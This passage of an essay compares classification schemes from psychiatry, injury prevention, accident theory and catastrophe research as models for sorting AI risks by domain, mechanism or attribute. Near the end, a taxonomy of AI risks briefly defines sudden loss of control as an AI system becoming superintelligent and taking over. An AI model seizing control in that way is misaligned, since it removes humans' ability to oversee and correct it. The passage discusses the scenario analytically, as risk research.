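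A diagnosis can help doctors even if it doesn't correspond to a natural category. Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in 2003 that psychiatrists were confusing validity with usefulness. They called a diagnosis defined by symptoms valid only if a natural boundary separates it from neighbouring conditions, so that few patients fall in between. A diagnosis defined by something more fundamental, such as the extra chromosome in Down syndrome, can also be valid. A diagnosis is useful if it gives doctors substantial information about outcome, treatment or causes. Usefulness comes in degrees and depends on the purpose, whereas validity in this sense does not. Kendell and Jablensky thought few psychiatric diagnoses were known to be valid but many were very useful.

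Blood pressure runs continuously from low to high, with no natural gap at the level where doctors start treatment, but a diagnosis of high blood pressure is useful because it identifies people whom drugs can protect from strokes. Domain labels for AI risks could be useful in the same way. A critic who shows that no clear line separates cyber from loss of control has shown that the labels are not valid in Kendell and Jablensky's sense, but still has to show that some other categories would predict more.

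### Several diagnoses, or one that covers too much

Critics of the DSM stress that many patients meet the criteria for more than one disorder. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* (Argyriou, Prestigiacomo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which between 45.7% and 75% of patients with major depression or generalised anxiety had both. Some of this overlap comes from the definitions, because the two disorders share four criteria: poor sleep, fatigue, restlessness and trouble concentrating. A patient with all four already meets several of the criteria for each diagnosis. The overlap may also reflect a common cause, or one disorder may bring on the other, and counting diagnoses does not distinguish between these explanations.

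The opposite complaint is that patients with the same diagnosis can have little in common. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, so two patients with five symptoms each may share only one. The rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and Argyriou and colleagues cite a study in which 1,500 patients with the diagnosis met the criteria in 170 different ways.

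The requirement for five symptoms has no deep justification. Aftab quotes Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, as saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". A patient with five symptoms gets the same label as one with nine, but a different label from one with four. Cutoffs like this affect who receives care. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented 14-year-old, Robin, whose anxiety falls just short of the criteria for every DSM disorder. Robin is therefore not eligible for services and gets steadily worse.

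Both complaints apply to AI risks. The attack on Hugging Face resembles a patient with two diagnoses, and "cyber" covers both an attack on an unpatched server and an email that tricks an employee. McGorry and colleagues say such mismatches occur because causes and sets of symptoms do not correspond one to one, as with HIV and syphilis. Sorting by symptoms will therefore put some unrelated cases together and separate some related ones.

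An obvious remedy is to add a category for the mixture. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the field trials, explains that antidepressants work markedly less well when a depressed patient is also anxious, so doctors have good reason to identify such patients. The DSM-5 working group proposed a diagnosis of mixed anxiety-depressive disorder. At the two sites that tested it, the pooled kappa was −0.004, meaning clinicians agreed about as often as they would have by chance. They could not apply this definition consistently, even though the distinction mattered for treatment. This is a reason for caution about premise 4 of the argument for mechanism categories, which requires people to identify a hazard's mechanism reliably and in advance.

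### Starting again from the brain or from the data

The US National Institute of Mental Health launched the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) in 2009 to move research away from DSM diagnoses. RDoC is a framework for planning studies, not for diagnosing patients. Researchers choose a mental function, such as cognitive control or the response to rewards, and the brain circuit that carries it out. They measure the function at several levels, from genes and brain activity to behaviour and self-reports, in people who function normally as well as people who are ill. A study of the response to rewards might recruit patients with depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and healthy volunteers.

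RDoC is the closest of the DSM's alternatives to sorting by mechanism, but it is expensive. Argyriou and colleagues note that few talking therapists have access to the necessary biological measurements, and that research linking biology to symptoms is in its infancy. McGorry and colleagues write that funders still largely award money by traditional diagnosis, although the institute set up RDoC to change that.

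The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) began in 2015, when a group of psychologists and psychiatrists decided to build a classification from statistics about which symptoms occur together. Its lowest level consists of narrow symptoms and traits, such as insomnia or suspiciousness. Those that often occur in the same people form syndromes, related syndromes form groups such as fear and distress, and these groups belong to six broad "spectra". The internalising spectrum, for example, includes depression and anxiety. A patient who would receive separate DSM diagnoses of depression and generalised anxiety gets a HiTOP profile with a high score for internalising and further scores at the narrower levels below it.

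| | DSM | RDoC | HiTOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Criteria agreed by experts | Mental functions and brain circuits | Symptoms and traits that occur together |
| Form | Mostly separate diagnoses | Dimensions | A hierarchy of dimensions |
| Role of causes | Mostly left out | Central, though many links are still unknown | Left out of the grouping |
| Use in clinics | Standard | None directly | Early trials and tools |

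HiTOP organises symptoms by their correlations, which may not reflect their causes, as Komasi, Hemmati and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Construct and criterion validity of the HiTOP spectra*. It is therefore not a classification by mechanism. Fever and headache occur together in influenza, malaria and meningitis, so a purely statistical method would group the two symptoms without separating the three diseases. In this respect HiTOP is closer to phenetics than to cladistics, although pheneticists compared whole organisms and HiTOP's developers look for symptoms that vary together across people.

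*New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* (Farías Venegas, Varela Espinoza et al., 2025) describes a distinction from earlier work by Allison Harvey and colleagues. A feature is "descriptively transdiagnostic" if it appears in several disorders, and "mechanistically transdiagnostic" if it helps to cause several. Low self-esteem appears in both depression and schizophrenia, but no comprehensive theory explains how it would help to cause or maintain them. Speed and irreversibility are descriptive in this sense when they appear in several AI hazards.

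McGorry and colleagues favour a third approach, clinical staging, which two of them helped to develop. Staging, borrowed from cancer medicine, records how far an illness has progressed, from early, unspecific distress to severe, lasting disorder. Doctors use safer treatments at early stages and accept more side effects later, when more is at stake. The nearest equivalent for AI hazards would be to match safeguards to how far a harm has developed, whatever its subject area or mechanism.

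### Do the alternatives predict better?

The strongest evidence comes from comparing continuous measures of mental disorder, such as a severity score, with categorical ones, such as the presence or absence of a diagnosis. In 2011, Kristian Markon, Michael Chmielewski and Christopher Miller combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants and found that continuous measures were 15% more reliable and 37% more valid. Validity here meant how strongly a measure correlated with other relevant measures. With a 37% higher correlation, researchers need about 53% as many participants to detect the same relationship, because the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/r², where r is the correlation.

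Most of this gain could come from keeping the severity score, rather than from a better theory of mental illness, because turning a score into a yes or no loses information. If severity follows a bell curve and doctors diagnose the top quarter of people, the diagnosis keeps only about 73% of the score's correlation with an outcome that rises steadily with severity. Using the score instead would raise the correlation by about 36%, almost exactly the increase Markon and his colleagues found. An AI company could gain something similar by recording how far a model is above or below a capability threshold, without changing its risk categories.

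Evidence for HiTOP's groupings is more mixed. McGorry and colleagues report that HiTOP has shown better reliability and predictive power than traditional diagnoses, but two of the paper's co-authors, Roman Kotov and Robert Krueger, are leading developers of HiTOP. Aftab, who is independent of the project, also sees advantages in the broad spectra, including better stability over time and stronger links to outside measures.

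A structure broadly like HiTOP's also appears in ordinary medical records. *The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program* (Ehteshami and Waldman, 2025) analysed 39 diagnoses in the records of 127,963 Americans. The best model had six correlated dimensions: fear, distress, externalising (conditions such as conduct disorder), substance use, thought problems, and neurodevelopmental disorders. The result held when the researchers split the sample in half. However, they used diagnoses that clinicians had already made, so overlapping definitions could have produced some of the correlations.

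The data did not always settle where to draw the lines. Models with a single internalising dimension fitted the records about as well as models that separated fear from distress, although other statistics helped the researchers choose between them. Classifying by symptoms therefore raises a difficulty similar to Craver's in deciding when two mechanisms count as one.

Komasi and colleagues found a result less favourable to HiTOP in western Iran. They studied 257 people with disorders involving distressing physical symptoms and 1,007 healthy people. A questionnaire covering five HiTOP spectra explained 26.9% of the variation in the severity of physical symptoms. Temperament questionnaires, which drew on theories of how personality develops in the brain, explained 39.2%. Adding the temperament scores to the HiTOP scores raised the variation explained by 14.6 percentage points, while adding the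 HiTOP scores to the temperament scores raised it by only 2.3.

The measures with a causal theory behind them predicted better, which could be taken as support for mechanism categories, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to HiTOP. Its sixth spectrum covers physical symptoms, which were the outcome the researchers were trying to predict. They also used seven temperament factors against five HiTOP ones. The study did not compare either set with DSM diagnoses, so it does not show whether HiTOP would have predicted better than the system it aims to replace.

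### Better forecasts, same treatment

Patients mainly need to know which treatment will help them, and a DSM diagnosis is often little help in choosing one. Argyriou and colleagues report that established treatments for a given diagnosis differ little in effect on average. Doctors also prescribe the same group of antidepressants for depression, generalised anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Lithium for bipolar disorder is one exception, but in many cases a different diagnosis would not have changed the prescription.

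A classification can improve forecasts without improving the choice of treatment. Argyriou and colleagues distinguish "predictive" patient features from "prescriptive" ones. Suppose treatment A works better than B for everyone, and its advantage is largest for anxious patients. Anxiety is then predictive, because it changes the size of the benefit, but the doctor should choose A either way. If A works better for anxious patients and B for calm ones, anxiety is prescriptive, because it changes which treatment the doctor should choose.

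The same distinction applies to the argument that mechanism categories would improve both forecasts of severity and choices of safeguard. A bank might learn that frauds with stolen records cause larger losses than frauds with cloned voices. If a one-day delay on payments is the best safeguard against both, the bank can forecast its losses better but has no reason to change its safeguard. To show that the categories help it choose safeguards, it would need to find frauds for which something else works better than a delay.

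HiTOP has not yet passed this kind of test. Few studies have used it directly to choose treatments, so Argyriou and colleagues reviewed studies of individual symptoms and traits that correspond to parts of it, focusing on cognitive behavioural therapy for conditions such as depression and anxiety. They found preliminary evidence that some of these features help predict who will benefit from which therapy, but they say the research has "a long way to go" before clinicians can rely on it. Farías Venegas and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that using HiTOP in clinics improves patients' outcomes. RDoC is even less useful to clinicians at present, because its developers did not design it for choosing treatments.

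The most promising results come from subgroups with a biological marker. Aftab summarises several that the DSM committee considered. About 27% of patients with depression have raised levels of a protein that indicates inflammation, and they respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the usual first choice. About another 25% show reduced activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control. These patients do poorly on the usual drugs but benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain. If such findings hold up, they fit premise 2's prediction that patients who share a process respond alike and that the process indicates which treatment to use.

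Outside Alzheimer's disease, no marker has been accurate enough for routine diagnosis. For example, people in the top tenth of genetic risk scores for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis, but if the usual chance is about 1%, theirs is only slightly above 2%.

### The 2026 roadmap

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published a plan for the next DSM, in five papers by a committee that had been working since 2024. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a four-part assessment:

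1. Contextual factors, such as income, living conditions, stage of life, daily functioning and quality of life.
2. Biological factors, including validated markers as they become available.
3. Diagnoses, which can be broad when a clinician knows little and specific when more information is available.
4. Features that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety.

Aftab relays the committee's example of a patient with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. A clinician using the current system would list those three diagnoses, and under the proposal would also record the patient's low income, the threat of losing a job, childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, an overactive response in a brain region involved in fear, and general anxiety. A company could similarly keep an AI hazard's domain label and add notes on its mechanism and on attributes such as speed.

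The committee kept diagnoses partly because clinicians have to make definite choices, such as whether to prescribe a drug. Diagnoses also have administrative uses. *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo and colleagues, 2026), the committee's main paper, describes the case of Rett syndrome, which DSM-IV had grouped with autism. The psychiatrists who wrote DSM-5 removed it after geneticists had identified its cause. Some American insurers, which relied on the manual, then stopped paying for treatment of its psychiatric symptoms, even though those symptoms had not changed. AI companies that replaced their domain labels could have the same problem if a safety team's duties or a regulator's rules applied only to the old categories.

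Oquendo and colleagues propose dropping the policy of neutrality about causes and acknowledging that biology and environment interact to produce mental disorders. They do not propose defining most disorders by cause, because too little is known about how these influences combine. They concede that the criticism that the DSM does not identify natural kinds is valid, but have found no replacement ready to adopt. They also want to discourage people from treating diagnoses as fixed things in nature, and hope that recording symptoms that cross diagnostic boundaries will help.

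Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) criticizes that answer, arguing that the committee largely overlooks the manual's central scientific problem, its lack of validity. Adding a page of biological and social information to a poorly defined diagnosis does not make the diagnosis any better defined. But the extra information could help a clinician treat the patient even if the diagnosis stayed the same, and researchers could later use it to look for better categories.

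Aftab welcomes much of the plan but thinks it has large gaps. It has no section for psychological traits such as personality, which therapists use constantly to plan treatment. He wants the manual to explain how each part of the assessment should affect treatment, state how well the evidence supports each diagnosis, and give reasons for its thresholds. He also suggests including HiTOP in an appendix, since several classifications can be legitimate at once. McGorry and colleagues had already proposed that researchers set thresholds by trying different cut-offs on the same patients and comparing how well each predicts outcomes that matter, including who benefits from treatment. A clinic could then use a low threshold for offering advice and a higher one for prescribing a drug with serious side effects.

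The committee calls its model part of "an evolving discussion", not a final product (Psychiatric Times, 2026). It wants an online manual that experts can update about once a year, and would like to change "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific". According to WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, the Association had set no strict timeline and had not chosen a name when it released the papers.

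A dispute in autumn 2026 showed why some psychiatrists want faster updates to the DSM. Postpartum psychosis is a severe illness in which a new mother loses touch with reality, but the current DSM does not list it as a separate diagnosis. Clinicians instead diagnose a mood disorder or a brief psychotic disorder and note that it began during pregnancy or within four weeks of the birth. Mirhom (2026), in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, argues that the illness has a distinct presentation and enough evidence to justify its own entry. Aftab (2026), in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis*, blames the DSM's convoluted procedures for the omission. Psychiatrists often defend the DSM as a practical tool that doesn't claim to identify distinct diseases, and he points out that such a tool ought to be easy to change when clinicians need a new category.

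## Causal classification in injury prevention and disaster research

Psychiatrists know too little about the causes of most disorders to define them by cause. The causes of injuries are usually much clearer, yet safety officials long sorted injuries by setting, such as road, home or work. In the early 1960s, two researchers proposed sorting them by physical cause instead. Researchers who study industrial accidents, environmental risks and global catastrophes later devised their own ways of sorting hazards across subject areas.

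### Injuries as transfers of energy

James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell University, wrote in 1961 that "Injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange". He proposed classifying the sources of injury by whether the energy was mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. William Haddon, a physician who later led the US road safety agency, independently reached nearly the same idea three months later. This scheme groups a fall from scaffolding with a fall downstairs at home and a car crash, because mechanical energy causes the injury in each case. It also groups a burn in a kitchen with a burn in a steelworks.

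In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon compared this change with the history of medicine. Doctors named diseases such as infantile paralysis by their symptoms until they found the causes, and then regrouped them by cause. Haddon looked for the equivalent of a germ, which he defined as something without which the particular damage cannot occur. Mechanical energy fits this definition because nobody breaks a bone in a fall without it. An earlier epidemiologist, John Gordon, had given that role to things like a loose floorboard, but people can fall without one.

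A few injuries fit the scheme awkwardly. Drowning does not transfer energy to the body, so Haddon added a group of agents, including water and carbon monoxide, that interfere with the body's own energy exchange. He treated frostbite as an injury from too little heat.

The type of energy does not determine how bad an injury will be. A rocket gives an astronaut an enormous amount of mechanical energy without causing harm, because it does so slowly enough. Hugh De Haven, who published a study in 1942 of people who survived falls from 50 to 150 feet, was the first to see how much depends on the conditions of impact and the body's tolerance. The average deceleration of someone who stops from speed v over a distance s is

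a = v² / (2s).

At 50 km/h, a person whose body stops within 5 centimetres against a hard dashboard decelerates at about 200 times the acceleration of gravity. If a seat belt and a crumpling car body extend the stop to 50 centimetres, the deceleration falls to about 20 times gravity. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* describes how John Stapp, properly strapped in, went from 632 miles per hour to zero in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. His average deceleration was also about 20 times gravity.

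Haddon even needed a risk attribute to separate injuries from diseases. A brief exposure to a concentrated toxic gas causes an "injury", while years of exposure to small amounts of the same gas cause a "disease". Since the cause is the same, he proposed distinguishing them by how quickly the damage appears, and counted only damage that appears within 48 hours as injury.

### The ten countermeasures

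Haddon's best-known contribution is a list of ten ways to interrupt the process that leads to an injury. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists them in order. All ten apply to a car crash, and all but one apply to a child burned by a kettle.

| Strategy | Car crash | Kettle burn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard | Make the trip unnecessary | Serve a cold drink |
| 2. Reduce its amount | Lower the speed limit | Boil less water |
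| 3. Prevent its release | Fit better brakes | Use a lid that locks |
| 4. Change its rate or distribution | Use seat belts and crumple zones | Use a spout that pours slowly |
| 5. Separate it from people in space or time | Give pedestrians their own paths and signals | Boil water while the child is asleep |
| 6. Put a barrier in between | Install a crash barrier | Put a gate across the kitchen door |
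| 7. Change its basic qualities | Pad the dashboard | Make the outside of a material that conducts heat poorly |
| 8. Strengthen the person | Treat haemophilia, which makes bleeding worse | None: skin cannot learn to withstand boiling water |
| 9. Counter the damage done | Stop the bleeding | Cool the burn under running water |
| 10. Stabilise, heal and rehabilitate | Surgery and physiotherapy | Skin grafts |

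Haddon also devised a matrix that sorts factors by stage (before, during or after an event) and by whether they concern the person, the source of energy or the surroundings. For a crash, *A life course approach to injury prevention* puts a driver's experience and a car's brakes before the event and seat belts during it.

The same ten strategies apply to all five forms of energy. Haddon's 1973 paper on the strategies applied them to burns in children, broken hips in elderly people, drownings, and damage by mobs to the White House. He thought they would also work for pollutants, drugs and microorganisms. Their usefulness therefore comes mostly from describing the steps from hazard to damage, while the type of energy narrows down what to do at each step. A bank could apply similar strategies to fraud that uses stolen customer records by keeping fewer records, protecting them from theft, delaying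 payments, and helping victims recover their money.

### What Haddon's approach achieved

Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety* cites an estimate that US vehicle safety standards saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002, and attributes those standards to Haddon's approach. That gives the classification too much credit. The period starts the year before Gibson's paper, when some cars already had seat belts and De Haven's research on surviving impacts was almost twenty years old. The estimate covers the effect of safer vehicles, but it does not show how many of the improvements engineers would have made without the classification.

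Haddon deserves credit for turning what De Haven and others had learned into a method that people could apply to any injury. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for failings in the people involved, such as careless driving. In *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, Runyan and Baker (2009) praise Haddon's ten strategies because they prompt people to consider options they would otherwise miss, such as not making a dangerous product. Most of the strategies also lead to passive protection, which works without effort by the person at risk. Runyan and Baker value the scheme as a source of countermeasures, but do not argue that it forecasts injuries better than categories based on setting.

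Agencies still count injuries by setting. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which Haddon once led, counts deaths on the roads, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts deaths at work. Setting helps determine who can act, since an employer can put guards on machines but cannot lower a speed limit. It also lets officials measure exposure and calculate deaths per mile driven or per hour worked, while mechanical energy in general has no obvious equivalent. A company could have similar reasons to keep counting AI incidents by subject while choosing safeguards by mechanism.

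### Complexity and coupling

Haddon started from how energy reaches the body. The sociologist Charles Perrow looked instead at the organisation of the industrial systems in which accidents happen. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, and published it as a book in 1984. As Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, the theory uses two axes:

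- **Interactive complexity** is the extent to which failures in different parts of a system can combine in ways that its designers and operators do not expect. Its opposite is linearity.
- **Tight coupling** means that a system has little slack, so that one failure quickly causes others before anyone can intervene. Its opposite is loose coupling.

| Industry | Interactions | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
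| Nuclear power | Complex | Tight | Small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread quickly |
| Dams | Linear | Tight | Operators can understand a failure but cannot isolate it |
| Universities | Complex | Loose | Surprises are common, but staff can find a substitute or reverse a decision |

Designers struggle to anticipate every interaction because there can be so many. If 100 components stand in a line and each affects only its neighbours, there are 99 pairs to check. If any component can affect any other, there are 4,950. At Three Mile Island, operators could easily have dealt with any of the four failures separately, and three of them had happened before. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was similar in that it grew out of unplanned contact between agents.

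Each of Perrow's axes suggests a countermeasure. Engineers can make a system more linear, or loosen its coupling so that a failure does not spread. He thought society should abandon or shrink some systems if they had great potential for catastrophe and nobody could redesign them. He also identified a conflict over who should make decisions when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. Operators close to the equipment are best placed to understand strange combinations of failures, which favours letting them decide. But tight coupling leaves little time, which favours rapid decisions from the top.

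Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider Perrow too pessimistic. They agree that backup equipment can add complexity and even cause accidents. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they point out that engineers have other options, such as replacing hazardous materials or removing unnecessary connections.

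The axes are much less help in predicting how many people an accident will kill. Perrow himself said the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl were not the kind of accident his theory describes, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. The gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in 1984. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic but lacked the other conditions, such as the wind and an unwarned population nearby. Death tolls from dam accidents also depend on such conditions. In 1963 a landslide into the reservoir behind Italy's Vajont dam sent a wave over the top. The dam stayed standing, but about 2,000 people who had received no warning died. When the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a few hours' notice kept the death toll low.

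### Can anyone measure Perrow's axes?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory's concepts are so ill-defined that its scope is unclear, that it applies to very few accidents, and that it is of little use for policy. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, quotes his complaint about the lack of "criteria for measuring complexity and coupling".

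Air traffic control illustrates the difficulty. Some researchers cited it as a complex, tightly coupled system with few accidents, which would count against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is neither, since controllers divide the airspace into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct mistakes. Perrow's own entry lists traffic control among complex, tightly coupled systems, but adds that separation rules have loosened it somewhat. If people infer from a good safety record that a system is loosely coupled, no safe industry can count against the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the related problem that a system that has never had a normal accident might still have one.

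Frederick Wolf tested normal accident theory on American oil refineries. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that there had been very few tests since 1984. According to Sammarco, Wolf calculated a complexity index from the number of processing units in a refinery, the pipes between them and the points where they connect. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, and more fires and explosions.

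These results are evidence that a narrow version of the theory predicts successfully. The index applies only to refineries, so it cannot show whether Perrow classified dams or universities correctly. Larger refineries also have more pipes that can leak, so the index may partly measure size. And most leaks are probably ordinary component failures rather than the rare combinations of failures that Perrow had in mind.

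*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) covered 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, two plants with identical equipment could belong in different places on Perrow's chart, and a plant could move on the chart after a budget cut.

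Sammarco tried to measure complexity in computer systems. He represented a simulated lighting control system as a graph, with arrows showing how variables depended on one another, and calculated 15 measures of its structure, such as the number of independent paths through it. Thirty-two people then used simpler and more complex versions of the system. Five of the 15 measures correlated with how predictable, observable and usable people found it, and all three qualities declined as complexity increased. So complexity can be measured in software, at least in a small case. However, Sammarco measured users' impressions, and confusing software does not always cause accidents.

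### Six classes of environmental risk

Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, two German risk researchers, sorted risks by their attributes in the late 1990s. They used eight criteria: the extent of damage, its probability, the uncertainty of those estimates, how widely the damage spreads, how long it persists, whether people can reverse it, how long it takes to appear, and how much social conflict or fear the risk provokes. Delay and persistence are easy to confuse. A chemical that causes cancer 30 years after exposure does delayed damage, while a chemical that stays in the soil for 30 years is persistent.

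Even if each of the eight criteria had only two values, high and low, there would be 2⁸ = 256 types of risk. Klinke and Renn explain in *Prometheus unbound*, their early report on the scheme, that so many types would be useless in practice and that many combinations have few or no real examples. They therefore looked for risks that were extreme on at least one criterion, and ended up with six classes named after figures and objects in Greek stories.

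| Class | Distinguishing features | Example | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Huge possible damage, very low probability | Nuclear accident | Reduce the possible damage and prepare for emergencies |
| Cyclops | Damage fairly well known, probability unknown | Earthquake | Study the probability and monitor for surprises |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Runaway greenhouse effect | Take precautions and improve knowledge |
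| Pandora's box | Widespread, persistent and irreversible | Long-lasting organic pollutants | Develop substitutes and limit releases |
| Cassandra | Probable and serious, but long delayed | Gradual climate change | Build awareness and long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Little expected damage, but great public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust and communicate the evidence |

The risk classes are named after figures from Greek myth whose stories illustrate them. For example, the Cyclops had one eye and so had only a partial view, and nobody believed Cassandra's accurate warnings. Scientific risk assessment guides the response to Damocles and Cyclops risks, precaution guides it for Pythia and Pandora risks, and public discussion is central for Cassandra and Medusa risks.

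The classes overlap. Climate change has delayed effects, but they are also widespread, persistent and partly irreversible, so it could go under Pandora's box as well as Cassandra. An official who chose Pandora's box would look for substitutes for fossil fuels, while one who chose Cassandra would try to persuade people to care about the distant future. Both responses are sensible, so classifying a risk helps to generate options but does not settle which deserves priority.

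Several of the criteria describe what people know or feel about a risk. A risk can therefore change class when research reduces uncertainty about it, even though the physical hazard stays the same. This matters for AI because, as Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty*, the category of "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act largely stands in for uncertainty about what AI models might do.

Klinke and Renn chose the strategies by reasoning from the definitions. If a risk's probability is unknown, it follows almost automatically that someone should study it. This makes the scheme sensible but hard to test, since the advice would be equally sound if the classes predicted nothing about future losses. A test would have to compare outcomes, for example by checking whether regulators who used the recommended strategy reduced harm more than those who used another. The advice is also less specific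 than Haddon's. A regulator who knows that a pollutant is persistent has good reason to stop its release early, but still needs to know how it escapes.

### Where catastrophes converge

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, combine causes and consequences. For any scenario that could kill a large share of humanity, they identify which critical system it disrupts (such as the food supply), how the disruption spreads around the world, and why people failed to prevent or limit it. In a large asteroid impact, for example, people fail to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight destroys harvests.

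They applied the first two questions to eight scenarios, including a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, nuclear war and weaponised AI. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war begin in unrelated ways, but all three could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Food production that does not depend on sunlight would help in each case.

Classifying risks by subject can make such a safeguard look less valuable than it is. Suppose a food programme costs 12 and would reduce the expected loss from each of the three scenarios by 5. If a different official were responsible for each scenario, each would count a benefit of only 5 and reject the programme, although its total benefit is 15. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure that helps with several risks is not automatically a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each scenario also matter.

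The three scenarios belong together only from the loss of sunlight onward. Preventing them takes different measures, such as disarmament for one and asteroid deflection for another. This is Craver's problem of where a mechanism begins, and here the answer depends on what the classification is for, because a planner responsible for food can start with the dust, while a diplomat working on disarmament has to start with the weapons.

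Avin and colleagues left their third question out of the table because it divides the scenarios too finely. A pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory accidentally released a virus. The same virus could spread in the same way and cause the same illness in both cases, but better laboratory procedures would prevent only the second pandemic. Their table is therefore more useful for finding shared ways to limit a catastrophe than for finding its preventable origins.

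Avin and colleagues propose their scheme for setting priorities, finding gaps in knowledge and identifying experts, but do not test its forecasts. Global catastrophes are too rare for a statistical test, but researchers could run a smaller one by comparing regional food shortages with different causes to see whether the same reserves helped in each. The scheme also retains subject areas, since Avin and colleagues tried to match their categories to academic disciplines so that officials facing a new risk could quickly work out whom to call.

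## AI frameworks that already use causes and attributes

Avin and colleagues kept subject areas in their scheme so that officials would know whom to call. Several AI frameworks also keep subject areas but add causes or risk attributes to them. Researchers may use these additions to look for safeguards that work against several risks, and companies may use them to decide which risks need a capability threshold.

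### Seven dimensions for six catastrophes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions. The risks are CBRN, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. In sudden loss of control, an AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over. In gradual loss of control, many smaller disruptions, such as AI systems displacing workers, weaken society until people lose their autonomy.

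The table gives Chin's codes for four of the risks. "Variable" means a dimension could take different values or is not especially relevant to the risk.

| Dimension | Question | CBRN | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause the harm? | Intentional | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something people don't want, or fail at something they do? | Competent | Competent | Competent | Competent |
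| Entity | Do humans, AI systems or both cause the harm? | Humans | Variable | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or do several interact? | Single | Single | Single | Multiple |
| Linearity | Does it follow a direct chain, or involve feedback and cascades? | Linear | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does it stay with those involved in the activity, or spill over to others? | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
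| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order | First-order | First-order | First-order |

CBRN and cyber offence differ on only one dimension, entity, because AI agents could in principle carry out a cyberattack without human involvement. Sudden and gradual loss of control differ on four dimensions: intent, entity, polarity and linearity. Sudden loss of control is closer to CBRN and cyber offence than to gradual loss of control, since it differs from each of them on only two dimensions. Most lists would still put both kinds of loss of control under one label and give CBRN and cyber offence separate labels.

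These counts treat "Variable" as different from every other code, which is debatable. If "Variable" can match any code, the counts fall but their order stays the same. Sudden loss of control then matches cyber offence on every dimension, and differs from CBRN on one dimension and from gradual loss of control on two.

This is weaker support than it looks for premise 3 of the argument for mechanism categories, that hazards under one domain label often differ in mechanism while hazards under different labels often share one. Chin chose three of the six risks partly because they had distinct combinations of codes, and gradual loss of control was one of the three. Its distance from the sudden kind partly reflects that choice. A fair test would need a sample of hazards chosen without regard to their codes.

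### Two codings of the same risk

The codes above come from Chin's summary table. In the detailed discussion of gradual loss of control, Chin codes competency and order as "Variable" instead of "Competent" and "First-order". Sudden and gradual loss of control differ on four of the seven dimensions in the summary table, but on six with the codes from the discussion.

The other 40 codes for the six risks match, so this mismatch is probably an editing slip. It is still informative because both versions are defensible. Chin's example of a second-order effect is political instability that follows mass unemployment. In Chin's scenario for gradual loss of control, people lose their jobs to AI and then lose their autonomy. By analogy, a careful reader could even code gradual loss of control as second-order, though neither version does.

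The codes for reach are also open to dispute. Chin codes CBRN as internalised, meaning the harm falls mostly on those directly involved in the activity. Most victims of a released pathogen would have had no connection to the AI model or the attack, so another analyst might well code the risk as externalised.

The person who designed the dimensions coded one risk in two different ways, and other users are unlikely to be more consistent. None of this measures reliability, though, which would require several people to code the same hazards independently.

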